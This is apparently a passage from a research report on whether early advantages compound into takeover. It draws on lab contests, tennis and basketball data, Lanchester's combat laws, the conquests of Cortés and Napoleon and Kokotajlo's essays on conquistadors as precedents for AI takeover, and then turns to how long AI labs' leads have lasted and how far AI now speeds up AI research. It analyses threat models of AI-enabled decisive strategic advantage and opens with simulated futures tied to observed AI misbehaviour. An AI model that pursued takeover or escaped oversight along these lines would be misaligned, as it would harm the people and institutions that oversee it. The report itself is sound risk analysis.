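Observed misbehaviour helps predict how a simulated future ends. When AI labour drew level with human labour, 60% of the futures in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today ended well, compared with 29% of those in which it was higher. When AI was doing five times as much of the work as people, the figures were 79% and 22%. But every future that ended well had a counterpart that ended badly, and observed misbehaviour in the two never differed by more than two percentage points.

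## Laboratory and sports evidence on early success

The models of sequential contests predict that an early win makes the next win more likely, because the side that falls behind has less reason to fight. This is hard to check against real contests, since whoever wins early may be the better player. Suppose one player in every pair has a 70% chance of winning each round, regardless of earlier results. The winner of the first round then also wins the second 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), even though the first win has no effect on the second round.

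Researchers call it momentum when a win itself improves the winner's later results. To detect it, they need early wins that came from luck. The economist Lionel Page looked for such wins in tennis matches whose first set ended in a close tie-break. He found that the winner of the tie-break won on average one game more in the second set. *Tennis* (Gelman 2009) reports this finding and an objection from Guy Molyneux, who thought the method was wrong in critical respects. The better player wins even close tie-breaks more often, so some of that extra game could reflect ability.

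Measuring how much each player improves after a win has the opposite fault, because it can hide real momentum. A player who wins the first round has often played unusually well in it and will tend to return to their usual level in the next.

### An experiment with lucky winners

*How success breeds success* (Descamps, Ke and Page, 2022) avoided both problems by letting a lottery pick the winner of each round. In the experiment, 438 students at two Australian universities competed in pairs for $20, which went to the first to win two rounds. In each ten-minute round, the students typed strings of 20 characters backwards. Every second of work cost them half a cent, and they could stop whenever they liked. A computer then drew the winner using the ratio formula with m = 1, so a student who completed 20 strings against an opponent's 18 had a 53% chance of winning the round.

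Among students with a 53% chance of winning the round, only the draw determined who won. Descamps and colleagues compared winners with losers whose chances had been within 2.5 percentage points of theirs. They also paired students of similar ability and told them so, to approximate the evenly matched rivals in the theory.

They ran the contest in four versions:

- *Standard*: after each round, the players learned who had won but not how many strings anyone had completed.
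- *Die in round 1*: a die picked the first winner, who was ahead without having earned it. Any momentum would have to come mainly from the incentives of being ahead.
- *Die in round 3*: nobody had to work in the last round, which takes away the leader's extra reason to fight in the second. The experience of having won remains.
- *Die in round 3, scores shown*: after round 1, both players also saw how each had performed and what their chances had been. The draw itself then gave them no further information about who was stronger.

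The table shows how round 1 winners differed in round 2 from comparable round 1 losers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is in percentage points and comes from the 240 students whom the researchers asked how likely they were to outperform their opponent.

| Version | Extra strings completed | Extra chance of winning round 2 | Extra confidence in outperforming the opponent |
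| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 4.0 (0.6 to 7.4) | 20 points (9 to 30) | 19 |
| Die in round 1 | 0.9 (−1.5 to 3.3) | 5 points (−2 to 11) | 8 |
| Die in round 3 | 2.7 (0.5 to 4.9) | 8 points (3 to 13) | 13 |
| Die in round 3, scores shown | 0.3 (−2.8 to 3.5) | 4 points (−4 to 12) | 0 |

In the standard contest, a lucky win had a large effect. Students typically completed about 19 strings in a round, and winners completed four more than comparable losers. The winners worked almost two minutes longer and typed faster.

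The incentives of being ahead seem to explain little of this. If two equally fast typists cared only about money and had to pay for every second they worked, both would work through the whole third round, at a cost of $3 each. Being tied after round 2 would then be worth $7 to each of them, so the leader would have $13 at stake in round 2 and the trailer $7. The leader should work for nearly ten minutes and the trailer for a little over five, which would put their chances of winning the round 30 percentage points apart (own arithmetic). When a die decided round 1, the difference was about half a minute and 5 percentage points, and the top of the confidence interval is only 11 points.

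The students may not have thought far enough ahead. Descamps and colleagues gave some of them four puzzles that require reasoning backwards from the end of a game, and only 11% solved the hardest. But students who solved more of the puzzles showed no sign of a larger effect, although the two groups compared had only 36 and 22 students.

Descamps and colleagues conclude that winning helps players in the next round by changing what they believe about their relative strength. In the standard contest, winning raised a student's own estimate of the chance of winning the next round by 21 percentage points, almost exactly as much as it raised the actual chance. Their estimate, which uses the lucky win as a source of variation in confidence, links ten extra points of confidence to about two extra strings, though they accept that a win might also affect performance in other ways.

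The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for momentum itself. The explanation rests largely on the difference between the two versions with a die in round 3, where the effect was 2.7 strings when the scores were hidden and 0.3 when they were shown. That difference has a confidence interval of roughly −1.5 to 6.2 strings (own arithmetic), so it could be due to chance.

If the explanation is right, an early defeat does the most damage to a side that is unsure of its own strength, and accurate information about both sides' strength would limit that damage. This kind of momentum would also be less durable than a lead in weapons, because later rounds provide new evidence about each side's strength.

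### Bidding for the next round

An earlier experiment supported nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments* (Mago, Sheremeta and Yates, 2012), 108 American students bid money instead of typing. A higher bid gave a better chance of winning the round, and both players paid their bids. The final prize was 100 francs, an experimental currency, worth $4 in total. Every student played 20 of these contests, each against a randomly chosen opponent.

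To separate incentives from psychology, Mago and colleagues designed a contest in which being ahead brings no extra reason to fight. They lowered m to 0.4 and added a prize of 25 francs for winning each round. If players follow the theory, a tied contest is worth 50 francs to each of them. In round 2, the leader gets 125 francs by winning or a tie worth 50 by losing, while the trailer gets 25 francs plus a tie worth 50 by winning or nothing by losing. Both have 75 francs at stake, so any remaining difference in their bids would point to psychology.

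| Contest | Leader's average bid in round 2 | Trailer's average bid | Contests over in two rounds, predicted | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| m = 1, no round prizes | 37.0 | 28.1 | 75% | 61% |
| m = 1, with round prizes | 28.5 | 23.5 | 63% | 58% |
| m = 0.4, with round prizes | 24.4 | 23.3 | 50% | 51% |

The leader bid significantly more in the two contests where the theory predicted it, but not in the third contest. When a contest went to a third round, the winner of the second round did not bid significantly more. Mago and colleagues therefore found that momentum came from incentives, with no effect from confidence.

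Some of the leaders' higher bids may have come from habit, since a student who always bids a lot is more likely to win round 1 and will also bid a lot in round 2. Luck matters more in deciding who wins round 1 at m = 0.4, so this bias would be smallest in that contest, which is also where the difference disappeared. The lotteries in the typing experiment handle this problem better.

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mago and colleagues showed both bids after every round, so players learned almost nothing more from winning, much as in the typing contest with the scores shown. Confidence did not clearly produce momentum in either case. The students who bid money also had 20 chances to learn how the contest worked, a table of winning odds and a calculator, which would have helped them respond to incentives. Anyone can enter a high bid, whereas typing speed depends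 partly on nerve and concentration.

The bids were also much higher than the theory predicts. In the contest without round prizes, the leader should have bid about 14 francs in round 2 and the trailer about 5, but the trailer bid six times the predicted amount. Assuming the players had equal chances in a third round, the winner of the first round won the contest about 80% of the time (own arithmetic). That is closer to the 75% expected if coin tosses decided each round than to the 87.5% the theory predicts.

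Mago and colleagues suggest several reasons for the high bids, including mistakes, wanting to win for its own sake, and being reluctant to abandon a contest after spending money on it. Bids fell with practice but were still too high in the last five contests. People who fought for reasons like these in a real conflict would be harder to discourage than the players in the models.

Other laboratory contests gave a similar result. Mago and Sheremeta (2025), in *New Hampshire Effect*, point out that in theory rivals should spend less when battles come one after another than when they all take place at once, because the loser of the first battle gives up. Irfanoglu, Mago and Sheremeta (2014), in *The New Hampshire effect*, found that rivals spent more when the battles came in sequence. As predicted, the winner of the first battle was much more likely to win the contest. But the early lead grew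 in this experiment because the winner spent more in the second battle. The loser did not spend less, so the discouragement effect had little to do with it.

### Points that land near the line

Professional athletes have more money at stake and much more practice than students. *Does Success Breed Success?* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) studies tennis shots that bounced very close to the lines of the court, where a few centimetres decide who wins the point. Even a player good enough to aim there needs luck for the ball to land just in rather than just out.

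Gauriot and Page's data covered 334,813 points in 3,561 matches between 2005 and 2009, according to *Like an economist at Wimbledon*, by the economics consultancy Oxera. Cameras recorded each bounce to within 0.36 cm. Gauriot and Page kept only balls that landed between 1 and 6 cm from a line, because the officials or the cameras might be wrong about closer ones. They also left out points that could end a game, because the serve may then change hands.

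Gauriot and Page found that, among men, winning a point raised the chance of winning the next one by 7.2% when they analyzed balls landing within 4 cm of the line, and by 5% when they analyzed balls landing between 2 and 6 cm from it. The effect was larger when the score was level or one point apart, and it vanished when one player was far ahead, such as at 4–0 or 5–0. That pattern fits the theory of incentives, since a single point matters most in a close game, but they could not rule out a psychological cause. They found no momentum among women.

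Even for men, such an effect is small and brief. If the larger figure is treated as a gap of 7.2 percentage points between players who have just won a point and those who have just lost one, and each point affects only the next, the gap falls to about half a percentage point two points later and practically zero after three (own arithmetic). The lucky point still counts toward the score and may decide a close game, but the momentum it creates fades. In an urn with m above 1, by contrast, an early lead improves the leader's odds in every later draw.

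Malueg and Yates (2010) studied tennis matches between equally skilled players. Mago and colleagues report that the tennis results also support the view that momentum comes from incentives rather than confidence. But Malueg and Yates could observe only who won, so they had to infer how hard the players were trying.

*Psychological Momentum and Gender* (2016), by contrast, finds a psychological effect. It studies single-stage contests between professionals, who have no later round to save effort for. One contestant starts with a psychological advantage that neither chose. This advantage improved men's performance but not women's. Two studies have now found momentum only in men, so it is risky to treat momentum as a general feature of competition, let alone of competition between organisations.

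Players can also give up one set to win the match. At the 2001 French Open, Fabrice Santoro let the fourth set go 6–0 because he was exhausted, then won the fifth 6–1. Oxera describes a similar match at Wimbledon in 2019, in which Nick Kyrgios lost the fourth set 6–0 in 18 minutes and won the fifth 6–1. To a bystander, both fourth sets would have looked like a collapse. Two matches selected as examples cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that a sudden drop in resistance is an unreliable sign that one side is beaten.

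### Basketball teams slightly behind at half-time

Being slightly behind might even help. Berger and Pope (2011) analysed more than 60,000 professional and college basketball games. They found that in the National Basketball Association (NBA), the top American league, teams slightly behind at half-time were 5.8 to 8 percentage points more likely to win than teams slightly ahead. The effect was smaller in college games and not always statistically significant. They reasoned that players treat the opponent's score as a target, and that people work harder when just short of a target than when past it.

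This finding, which became influential, is the reverse of momentum. *Does Losing Lead to Winning?* (Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2020) retested it with more games and more sports. The paper plots a team's chance of winning the match against its half-time lead and looks for a jump at zero. Teams that are barely ahead and barely behind should otherwise be alike, so a jump would be the effect of being behind.

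The effect was even larger, at 8.3 percentage points, in NBA games from the years that Berger and Pope had studied. It did not appear in NBA games from other years, college games, the women's professional league, American football or rugby. In 14,945 matches of the main Australian football league, being slightly behind lowered a team's chances of winning by 3.4 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −9.2 to 2.4. In a smaller Australian league, the estimate was zero.

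When Klein Teeselink and colleagues pooled all the sports, they found that being slightly behind raised the probability of winning by 1.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate was almost zero when they left out the games that others had already analysed. The original result was therefore probably a fluke in the years studied, or at most an effect limited to one league at one time.

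The same data are also evidence against strong momentum from a narrow lead, because teams that were barely ahead at the break got no lasting benefit from it. The data provide little evidence about large leads. Klein Teeselink and colleagues left out low-scoring sports partly because a deficit that is hard to make up is more likely to discourage a team than to motivate it.

### Contests in which the winner gains no resources

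In nearly all of the contests described here, an early win leaves both sides as well equipped as before. A tennis player who wins a point, for example, does not get a better racket. The early winner carries forward a score, some confidence and perhaps a small round prize that cannot be used to improve the odds. Descamps and colleagues note that success can also bring more resources and opportunities, but they treat this as a separate cause and exclude it from their experiment. These studies therefore test the effects of psychology and incentives, and a null result is not evidence that captured weapons or computing power would fail to compound.

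A material gain could easily matter more than anything measured here. In the standard typing contest, the winner of round 1 won round 2 roughly 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If each string the round 1 winner typed in round 2 had also counted double, the odds would have been 3 to 1, a 75% chance of winning, even with both players' effort unchanged. A second win and another doubling would raise the odds to 6 to 1, or 86% (own arithmetic). Confidence can hardly keep growing like that, since a player who is already sure of winning can't become more confident.

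Fixed rules also limit compounding in sports. A basketball game ends after a set time, the next one starts at 0–0, and the leader can't use its lead to change the scoring. The rules also bar other teams from helping whoever is losing. In a war, a side that is ahead may keep fighting until its opponent has nothing left, and outsiders may join either side. Laboratory and sports studies don't show which of these two differences has the stronger effect.

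The stakes were also low. A student who gave up on the second round of a typing contest lost a chance at $20, and professional players who lose a match will play another one soon. In the models, a penalty for defeat can make a discouraged side fight hard instead of giving up, but none of these contests had one. Even without one, students kept competing after losing a round far more often than theory predicted.

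## Battles and conquests in the historical record

Wars can bring material gains that laboratory contests and sports do not. They also involve the feedback that Lanchester's square law describes, in which a side's losses reduce its ability to inflict losses on the enemy. Analysts have tested that law against real battles since the 1950s.

### Lanchester's laws in single battles

J. H. Engel published the best-known test of Lanchester's square law in 1954, using American records from Iwo Jima, a Pacific island that US forces took from Japan in early 1945. Stymfal (2022) reexamined the same records in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*. About 54,000 Americans landed at the start, and another 19,000 followed within a week. They faced 21,500 Japanese soldiers, nearly all of whom fought to the death.

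Engel divided total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American troop numbers, which gave 0.0106 Japanese casualties per American per day. He used that rate to calculate how many Japanese soldiers were left each day, and then found that each one put about 0.0544 Americans out of action per day. A dug-in defender was therefore about five times as effective as an attacker. Under the square law, 21,500 such defenders could have fought about 49,000 Americans to a draw (own arithmetic).

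The resulting curve follows the number of American troops in action very closely. Engel judged the fit by eye. Stymfal calculated an R² of 0.994, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. He then tried other laws on the same records.

| Law | What a side's losses depend on | Best R² at Iwo Jima |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Square | The enemy's numbers | 0.994 |
| Linear | Both sides' numbers, multiplied together | 0.903 |
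| Logarithmic | Its own numbers only | 0.941 |

The logarithmic law, in which the enemy's strength doesn't affect an army's losses, suits an army that loses most of its men to disease. It clearly doesn't describe Iwo Jima, yet it scores 0.94 for that battle. Stymfal also found that a wide range of exponents near those of the square law score above 0.99.

A model can easily score well here because the test compares troop totals instead of daily losses. The American total jumps when reinforcements land and then declines, and a model given the true starting numbers and reinforcements will reproduce much of that pattern. Nobody has daily figures for the Japanese, so Engel calculated their numbers using the law he was testing. Stymfal calculated the Japanese kill rate day by day and found that it varied a great deal and tended to fall, whereas Lanchester assumed that it stays constant.

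Iwo Jima was also an unusually good match for the model because one side had no replacements and nowhere to retreat. MacKay's *Lanchester combat models* suggests that such battles seldom produce accurate daily records and that good records usually describe a series of small engagements.

Daily figures for both sides exist for the Ardennes, where Germany launched its last great offensive in the west in December 1944. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, found that the linear law fit ten days of these figures. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used figures for the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear law nor the square law fit.

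*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) explained the disagreement by showing that many different versions of the equations fit these battles about equally well, and none fits them very well. For Kursk, the 1943 tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union, R² was about 0.1 for all three laws, according to *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010).

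Lucas and Dinges tried to improve the fit at Kursk by splitting the battle into four phases, including the German attack on prepared defences and the later withdrawal. This raised R² to about 0.8, but a model that assumed average losses for each phase and ignored the size of the armies also reached 0.8.

Pincombe and colleagues then looked at the ratio of Soviet to German losses. If the square law held, this ratio would fall on days when the Soviets had a larger advantage in numbers. It rose instead, with a correlation of 0.70. Commanders may have sent more men where they expected heavy losses, which would make large numbers appear to cause heavy losses.

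At Kursk, ammunition was a better guide to losses than headcount. Pincombe and colleagues multiplied the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day by the number of Soviet soldiers, and found that the product had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses. Lanchester's feedback requires an army to fire less as it shrinks, but from the fourth day, the amount the Germans fired was unrelated to how many German soldiers were in the battle.

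### Hundreds of battles

A single battle can be unusual, so other analysts have compared many. D. Willard studied battles fought between 1618 and 1905. Janice Fain repeated his test on 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944 in her article *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (1977, reprinted by the Dupuy Institute).

Willard and Fain both studied how the ratio of casualties changes with the ratio of forces. Lanchester's laws predict an exponent between 0 and 1, so an army with a larger advantage in numbers should inflict at least as many casualties for each one it suffers as an army with a smaller advantage. Willard's estimates ran from −0.27 to −0.87, and Fain's was −0.59. With Fain's exponent, doubling an army's advantage in numbers is associated with about a third fewer enemy casualties for each of its own (own arithmetic). The correlation was weak, though, at −0.26.

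The wrong sign probably arises because commanders tend to bring large forces when they attack fortified positions, where Fain found that defenders killed at almost three times the attackers' rate. When she replaced headcounts with scores that also covered terrain, weapons, posture and morale, the exponent was +0.47, but the scores explained only about 9% of the variation in casualty ratios.

Lawrence (2009), in *Comparing Force Ratios to Casualty Exchange Ratios*, plotted 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 and 628 engagements from 1904 to 1991. He was testing military rules of thumb, such as a US Army manual's statement that a force with five times the enemy's combat power would suffer a fifth of the enemy's losses. He found no clear pattern in either period and called the modern data "mostly just noise". Lanchester had expected numbers to matter more in modern war than in earlier wars, but Lawrence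 saw no sign of this. In *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), he concluded that the equations had failed for land warfare.

Troop numbers also predict victory poorly. In Lawrence's counts of 564 engagements between 1600 and 1973, from the Dupuy Institute, attackers with at least as many men as the defenders won 68% of the time, and outnumbered attackers won 57% of the time (percentages calculated for this report from his counts). An outnumbered commander usually attacks only with some other advantage, such as surprise or better troops, so the 11-point difference understates the value of extra men.

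All this counts against using headcounts in a model of compounding. Effective strength may still compound, but nobody has measured it well enough to test whether it does.

### Whether conquest pays for more conquest

Between battles, an army can use what it has won to grow stronger. In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls resources cumulative if holding them helps a state protect or acquire others. He argues that conquest has become less cumulative in modern times. A conqueror can carry off grain or gold, but a knowledge-based economy needs people to move and communicate freely, which an occupier has reason to prevent.

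In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman examined occupations of industrial societies, including Germany's in western Europe during the Second World War. He found that a ruthless occupier can extract a great deal, because modern societies produce a large surplus and the railways, offices and telephones that make them productive also make them easier to police.

Germany's early gains gave it resources for further conquest. It occupied the Czech lands in March 1939 almost without fighting and took over their arms factories. When it invaded France in May 1940, three of its ten armoured divisions relied heavily on Czech tanks. It then charged France 20 million marks a day for the occupation, far more than the occupation cost.

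Germany still lost the war, because its enemies gained even more from mobilising and from new allies. In 1941 Germany captured about three million Soviet soldiers, but the Soviet Union raised new armies, moved factories east and, with American and British help, outproduced Germany.

The first battles of a war are therefore an unreliable guide to who wins it. The Union lost at Bull Run in 1861 but won the American Civil War. American troops suffered a heavy defeat at Kasserine in Tunisia in February 1943, but the Allies had cleared North Africa by May. These are hand-picked exceptions, and states that win early battles probably win the war more often than not. As with the tennis results, however, even a strong correlation would not by itself show that early victories cause later ones, because the stronger side tends to win both.

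### Mexico in 1519 and Russia in 1812

The Spanish conquest of Mexico is one of the clearest cases of gains that led to further gains. Kokotajlo (2020) summarises it in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, warning that he is not a historian. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, many of whom resented its rule. As Cortés marched inland, he fought some local groups and allied with others, so his force grew even as he lost Spaniards.

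Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor hostage. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. Then the capital rose against him. In mid-1520 the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses, and Cortés lost nearly everything he had gained in the city.

Cortés kept his alliance with Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state hostile to the Aztecs, and from there recruited other cities. By May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 on the Aztec side. Tenochtitlan fell that summer. Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army that took it, so nearly all the growth came from people who joined or changed sides. After the victory, the Spaniards broke their treaties and ruled their allies too.

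Napoleon's invasion of Russia began from a far stronger position. Charles Joseph Minard, a French engineer who charted the campaign in 1869, put the army at 422,000 men when it crossed the Russian border in June 1812. Napoleon's earlier conquests had helped him raise this army. About half of the troops came from outside France, many of them from states he had beaten or brought under his control.

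According to Minard, only 100,000 of Napoleon's men reached Moscow in September. The army had lost or left behind three-quarters of its strength while still advancing. The largest battle on the way, at Borodino, caused about 30,000 casualties. Most of the rest fell ill, starved, deserted or stayed behind to guard a supply line that grew to more than 800 kilometres. The Tsar refused to negotiate and raised more troops, and Napoleon had to turn back. Minard estimates that 10,000 men came out of Russia.

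Damping was therefore strong enough to shrink the army before Napoleon had suffered a major defeat. His earlier gains then began to work against him, as Prussia, which had sent troops to the invasion, changed sides early in 1813 and Austria followed in August. When an ally with 20,000 soldiers changes sides, the difference in size between the two armies shifts by 40,000. Napoleon raised a new army and won several battles that year, but the coalition beat him at Leipzig in October, and he abdicated in April 1814.

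Coalitions against a leader don't form automatically. In 1805 Prussia stayed neutral while Napoleon defeated Austria, and in 1806 he defeated Prussia. His enemies had let him fight them one at a time, as in Lanchester's example of an army that fights the two halves of its opponent's force in turn. They combined effectively only after his failed invasion of Russia showed that he could lose. Levine and Modica describe this kind of late intervention in their model of outsiders.

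Like Napoleon, the Aztecs were the leading power in their region and faced a coalition. Their subjects and rivals joined it once a credible challenger appeared. The defections that checked Aztec power were compounding gains for Cortés, so an observer who counted Tlaxcala as neutral would have misjudged the strength of both sides.

### How many years ahead is enough

Kokotajlo has also used history to argue that a modest technological lead could give someone a decisive strategic advantage. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he responds to the view that AI will develop like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many competitors close together and coalitions restraining the leader.

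He first claims that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. Steam and iron made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and aircraft of any decade would have beaten those of three decades before. If progress becomes 10 times faster, he reasons, a 3-year lead should have the same effect as a 30-year lead did then, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months should.

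No industrial power got 30 years ahead of the others. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs took it abroad. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep secrets better, for much the same reasons he later gave Davidson. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project but still needed four more years to build its own bomb. He put the chance that a single project could take over the world in such a future at 30% or more.

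The later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdrew the original's central argument, which had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project with 100 ideas that nobody else has is a year ahead if its field produces 100 ideas a year. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year and publishes most of them, the same 100 ideas give the project a lead of about five weeks (own arithmetic).

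If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. In Davidson's model, for example, the smaller country remained 17 years behind. Once most progress is public, the lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still thought a company that did 30% of the important research at the start would probably gain a decisive advantage, and that a company could take over a government from within instead of fighting it.

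He also stood by the claim about 30 years, which is weaker than it looks because beating an old fleet is much easier than governing the country that owned it. The United States was more than 30 years ahead of the Taliban in military technology when it invaded Afghanistan in 2001, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021. Kokotajlo himself says that any great power of 1910 could have taken Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted, which fits his opponents' view that coalitions form to stop a power from taking over.

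### What the conquistadors had going for them

In his essay on the conquistadors, the Spanish conquerors of the Americas, Kokotajlo argues that a small force with a moderate advantage can sometimes take over a much larger society. Besides Cortés, he describes Francisco Pizarro, who arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor in an ambush. Pizarro and his successors ruled through puppet emperors, one of whom escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake the capital. The Spaniards also fought one another and didn't complete the conquest until 1572.

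Kokotajlo's other example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo attributes all three successes to somewhat better technology combined with experience of conquest and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have done the same.

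Historians give more weight to the conditions the invaders found when they arrived. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) ranks disease and divisions among native peoples first, followed by steel weapons. In Mexico, smallpox killed the emperor who had taken over after the Spaniards fled. Pizarro arrived in Peru during an epidemic and just after a civil war. On this account, the invaders' victories depended on local conflicts already under way, and the Tlaxcalans could reasonably have thought they were the ones using the Spaniards.

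Kokotajlo accepts part of this. Allies are central to his own account because they explain how so few men could win. He thinks disease mattered mainly because it caused chaos that the Spaniards could exploit. Smallpox reached central Mexico only after Cortés had first entered the capital, it killed his allies as well, and the defenders still had a very large army at the end. Disease played no part in Afonso's success. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

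The timing of the epidemic supports him on the early part of the campaign, but the argument for the importance of allies is hard to rebut. Without Tlaxcala, Cortés would have had nowhere to recover in 1520. His technology helped make him worth joining, but only because many people already wanted to bring down the Aztecs. The example is therefore weak evidence of how a small force would do against a society without such divisions. Disease probably mattered more after the fall of Tenochtitlan. It greatly reduced the native population over the following decades, which made it much harder for former allies to throw the Spaniards out.

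### Conquests that failed early

Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit the argument. He says that three men from neighbouring countries succeeded within a few decades, and that the conquistadors didn't have "many failed attempts and a few successes". But other expeditions from the same period did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that Cortés defeated in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. Four of them survived to reach Mexico. Hernando de Soto brought about 600 men to Florida in 1539, wandered for three years and died without conquering anything. Afonso himself failed in 1513 to take Aden, which guards the approach to the Red Sea.

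Attempts at conquest that fail early often leave little trace, so the historical record over-represents those that succeeded. One of the four survivors of Narváez's expedition wrote a book, and without it people would know far less about what happened to the other men. Suppose 1,000 small bands each set out to conquer a neighbour, and each has to win seven battles in a row at even odds. About eight will succeed by luck (own arithmetic). Each of the eight will have an unbroken run of victories and a growing territory, as if its early gains had compounded, although winning never improved its odds. A fair test would need a list of all the bands that set out, and no such list exists for the conquistadors or most other conquerors.

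Collections of battles have the opposite bias. A state that sees no hope may give up without fighting, so the largest advantages often produce no battle to record. Germany occupied the Czech lands without a battle in 1939 and used Czech tanks to invade France, but a count of battles would omit that gain.

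## AI leads and unauthorised AI actions observed so far

Most early failures are missing from the history of conquest, but AI developers release models that fall behind as well as models that lead, so outsiders can check whether leads have grown. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from more than 50 tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary (GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is fixed at 150), so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

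### How long leads have lasted

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to hold the lead between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, for OpenAI's o1, was 98 days. If leads had compounded, they should have become longer, but all 17 were shorter than GPT-4's.

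A company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, which kept OpenAI in the lead for 194 days in a row (own arithmetic). Epoch's scores suggest that OpenAI also led for most of the period between December 2025 and June 2026, with successive versions of GPT-5. Globaia, which charts the same index, counts 12 changes of leading company between March 2023 and November 2026. After GPT-4's long lead, each company's lead lasted a little under three months on average (own arithmetic).

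Some of these leads are smaller than the margin of error. In Epoch's June 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with an error range of more than 11 points. Which model leads can also depend on the index. In September, Epoch's index ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, but Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second to Claude Fable 5.1.

Public rankings also leave out models that companies have not released. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2". The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called it probably the best model in the world. By October Anthropic had finished training two more, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A company's lead could therefore be larger than the index shows.

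### How far behind the followers are

One measure of how quickly AI capabilities spread is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the leading model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the earlier leading model.

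| Comparison | Period | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight models behind the leading models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models behind the leading models | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed models, cyber capabilities only | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese models behind American models | Since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

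The cyber figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI also made the comparison between countries and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. The overall open-weight lag may have grown by a month, but the later estimate covers only five months. The cyber figure is a different measure, so it doesn't show that the lag grew again over the summer. Epoch says its four-month estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

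The gap in ability can grow even if followers stay the same number of months behind, as in Davidson's model. With a six-month lag, the gap is 7.5 index points if the frontier advances by 15 points a year, and 14.5 if it speeds up to 29 points a year (own arithmetic). Whether the larger gap helps the leader depends on whether the odds of winning follow the ratio or the difference between the two sides' strengths, and nobody knows how index points translate into either.

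All these figures concern technology. In Sytsma's model, a lead can also grow through wider deployment and more hardware, which the index doesn't measure.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A company that has stayed level with its rivals could pull ahead if its AI began to do much of the research. Anthropic has tried to measure how close it is to that point. Its automation index, published in September 2026, divides the work of making its models into 378 types of task. Each month, Anthropic rates how much of the work its model Claude does, on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated).

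Globaia reports that, by this measure, Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026, then 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26% in August. Leading means that Claude takes a general request and does most of the task, and a person approves the result. In August, AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but no work was fully automated.

Anthropic used Claude to make the ratings. Claude's ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time, whereas two staff members rating the same task matched 35% of the time. The ratings therefore look reasonably consistent, but all the data come from Anthropic.

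A 26% share may not speed research up much. If those tasks had taken 26% of researchers' time and Claude now did them instantly, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74, own arithmetic). Any further gain would have to come from AI's help with the rest of the work.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They interviewed about 15 staff and saw scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys. METR published its report on 5 November.

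METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup was 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since then. The table lists METR's figures alongside others from 2026.

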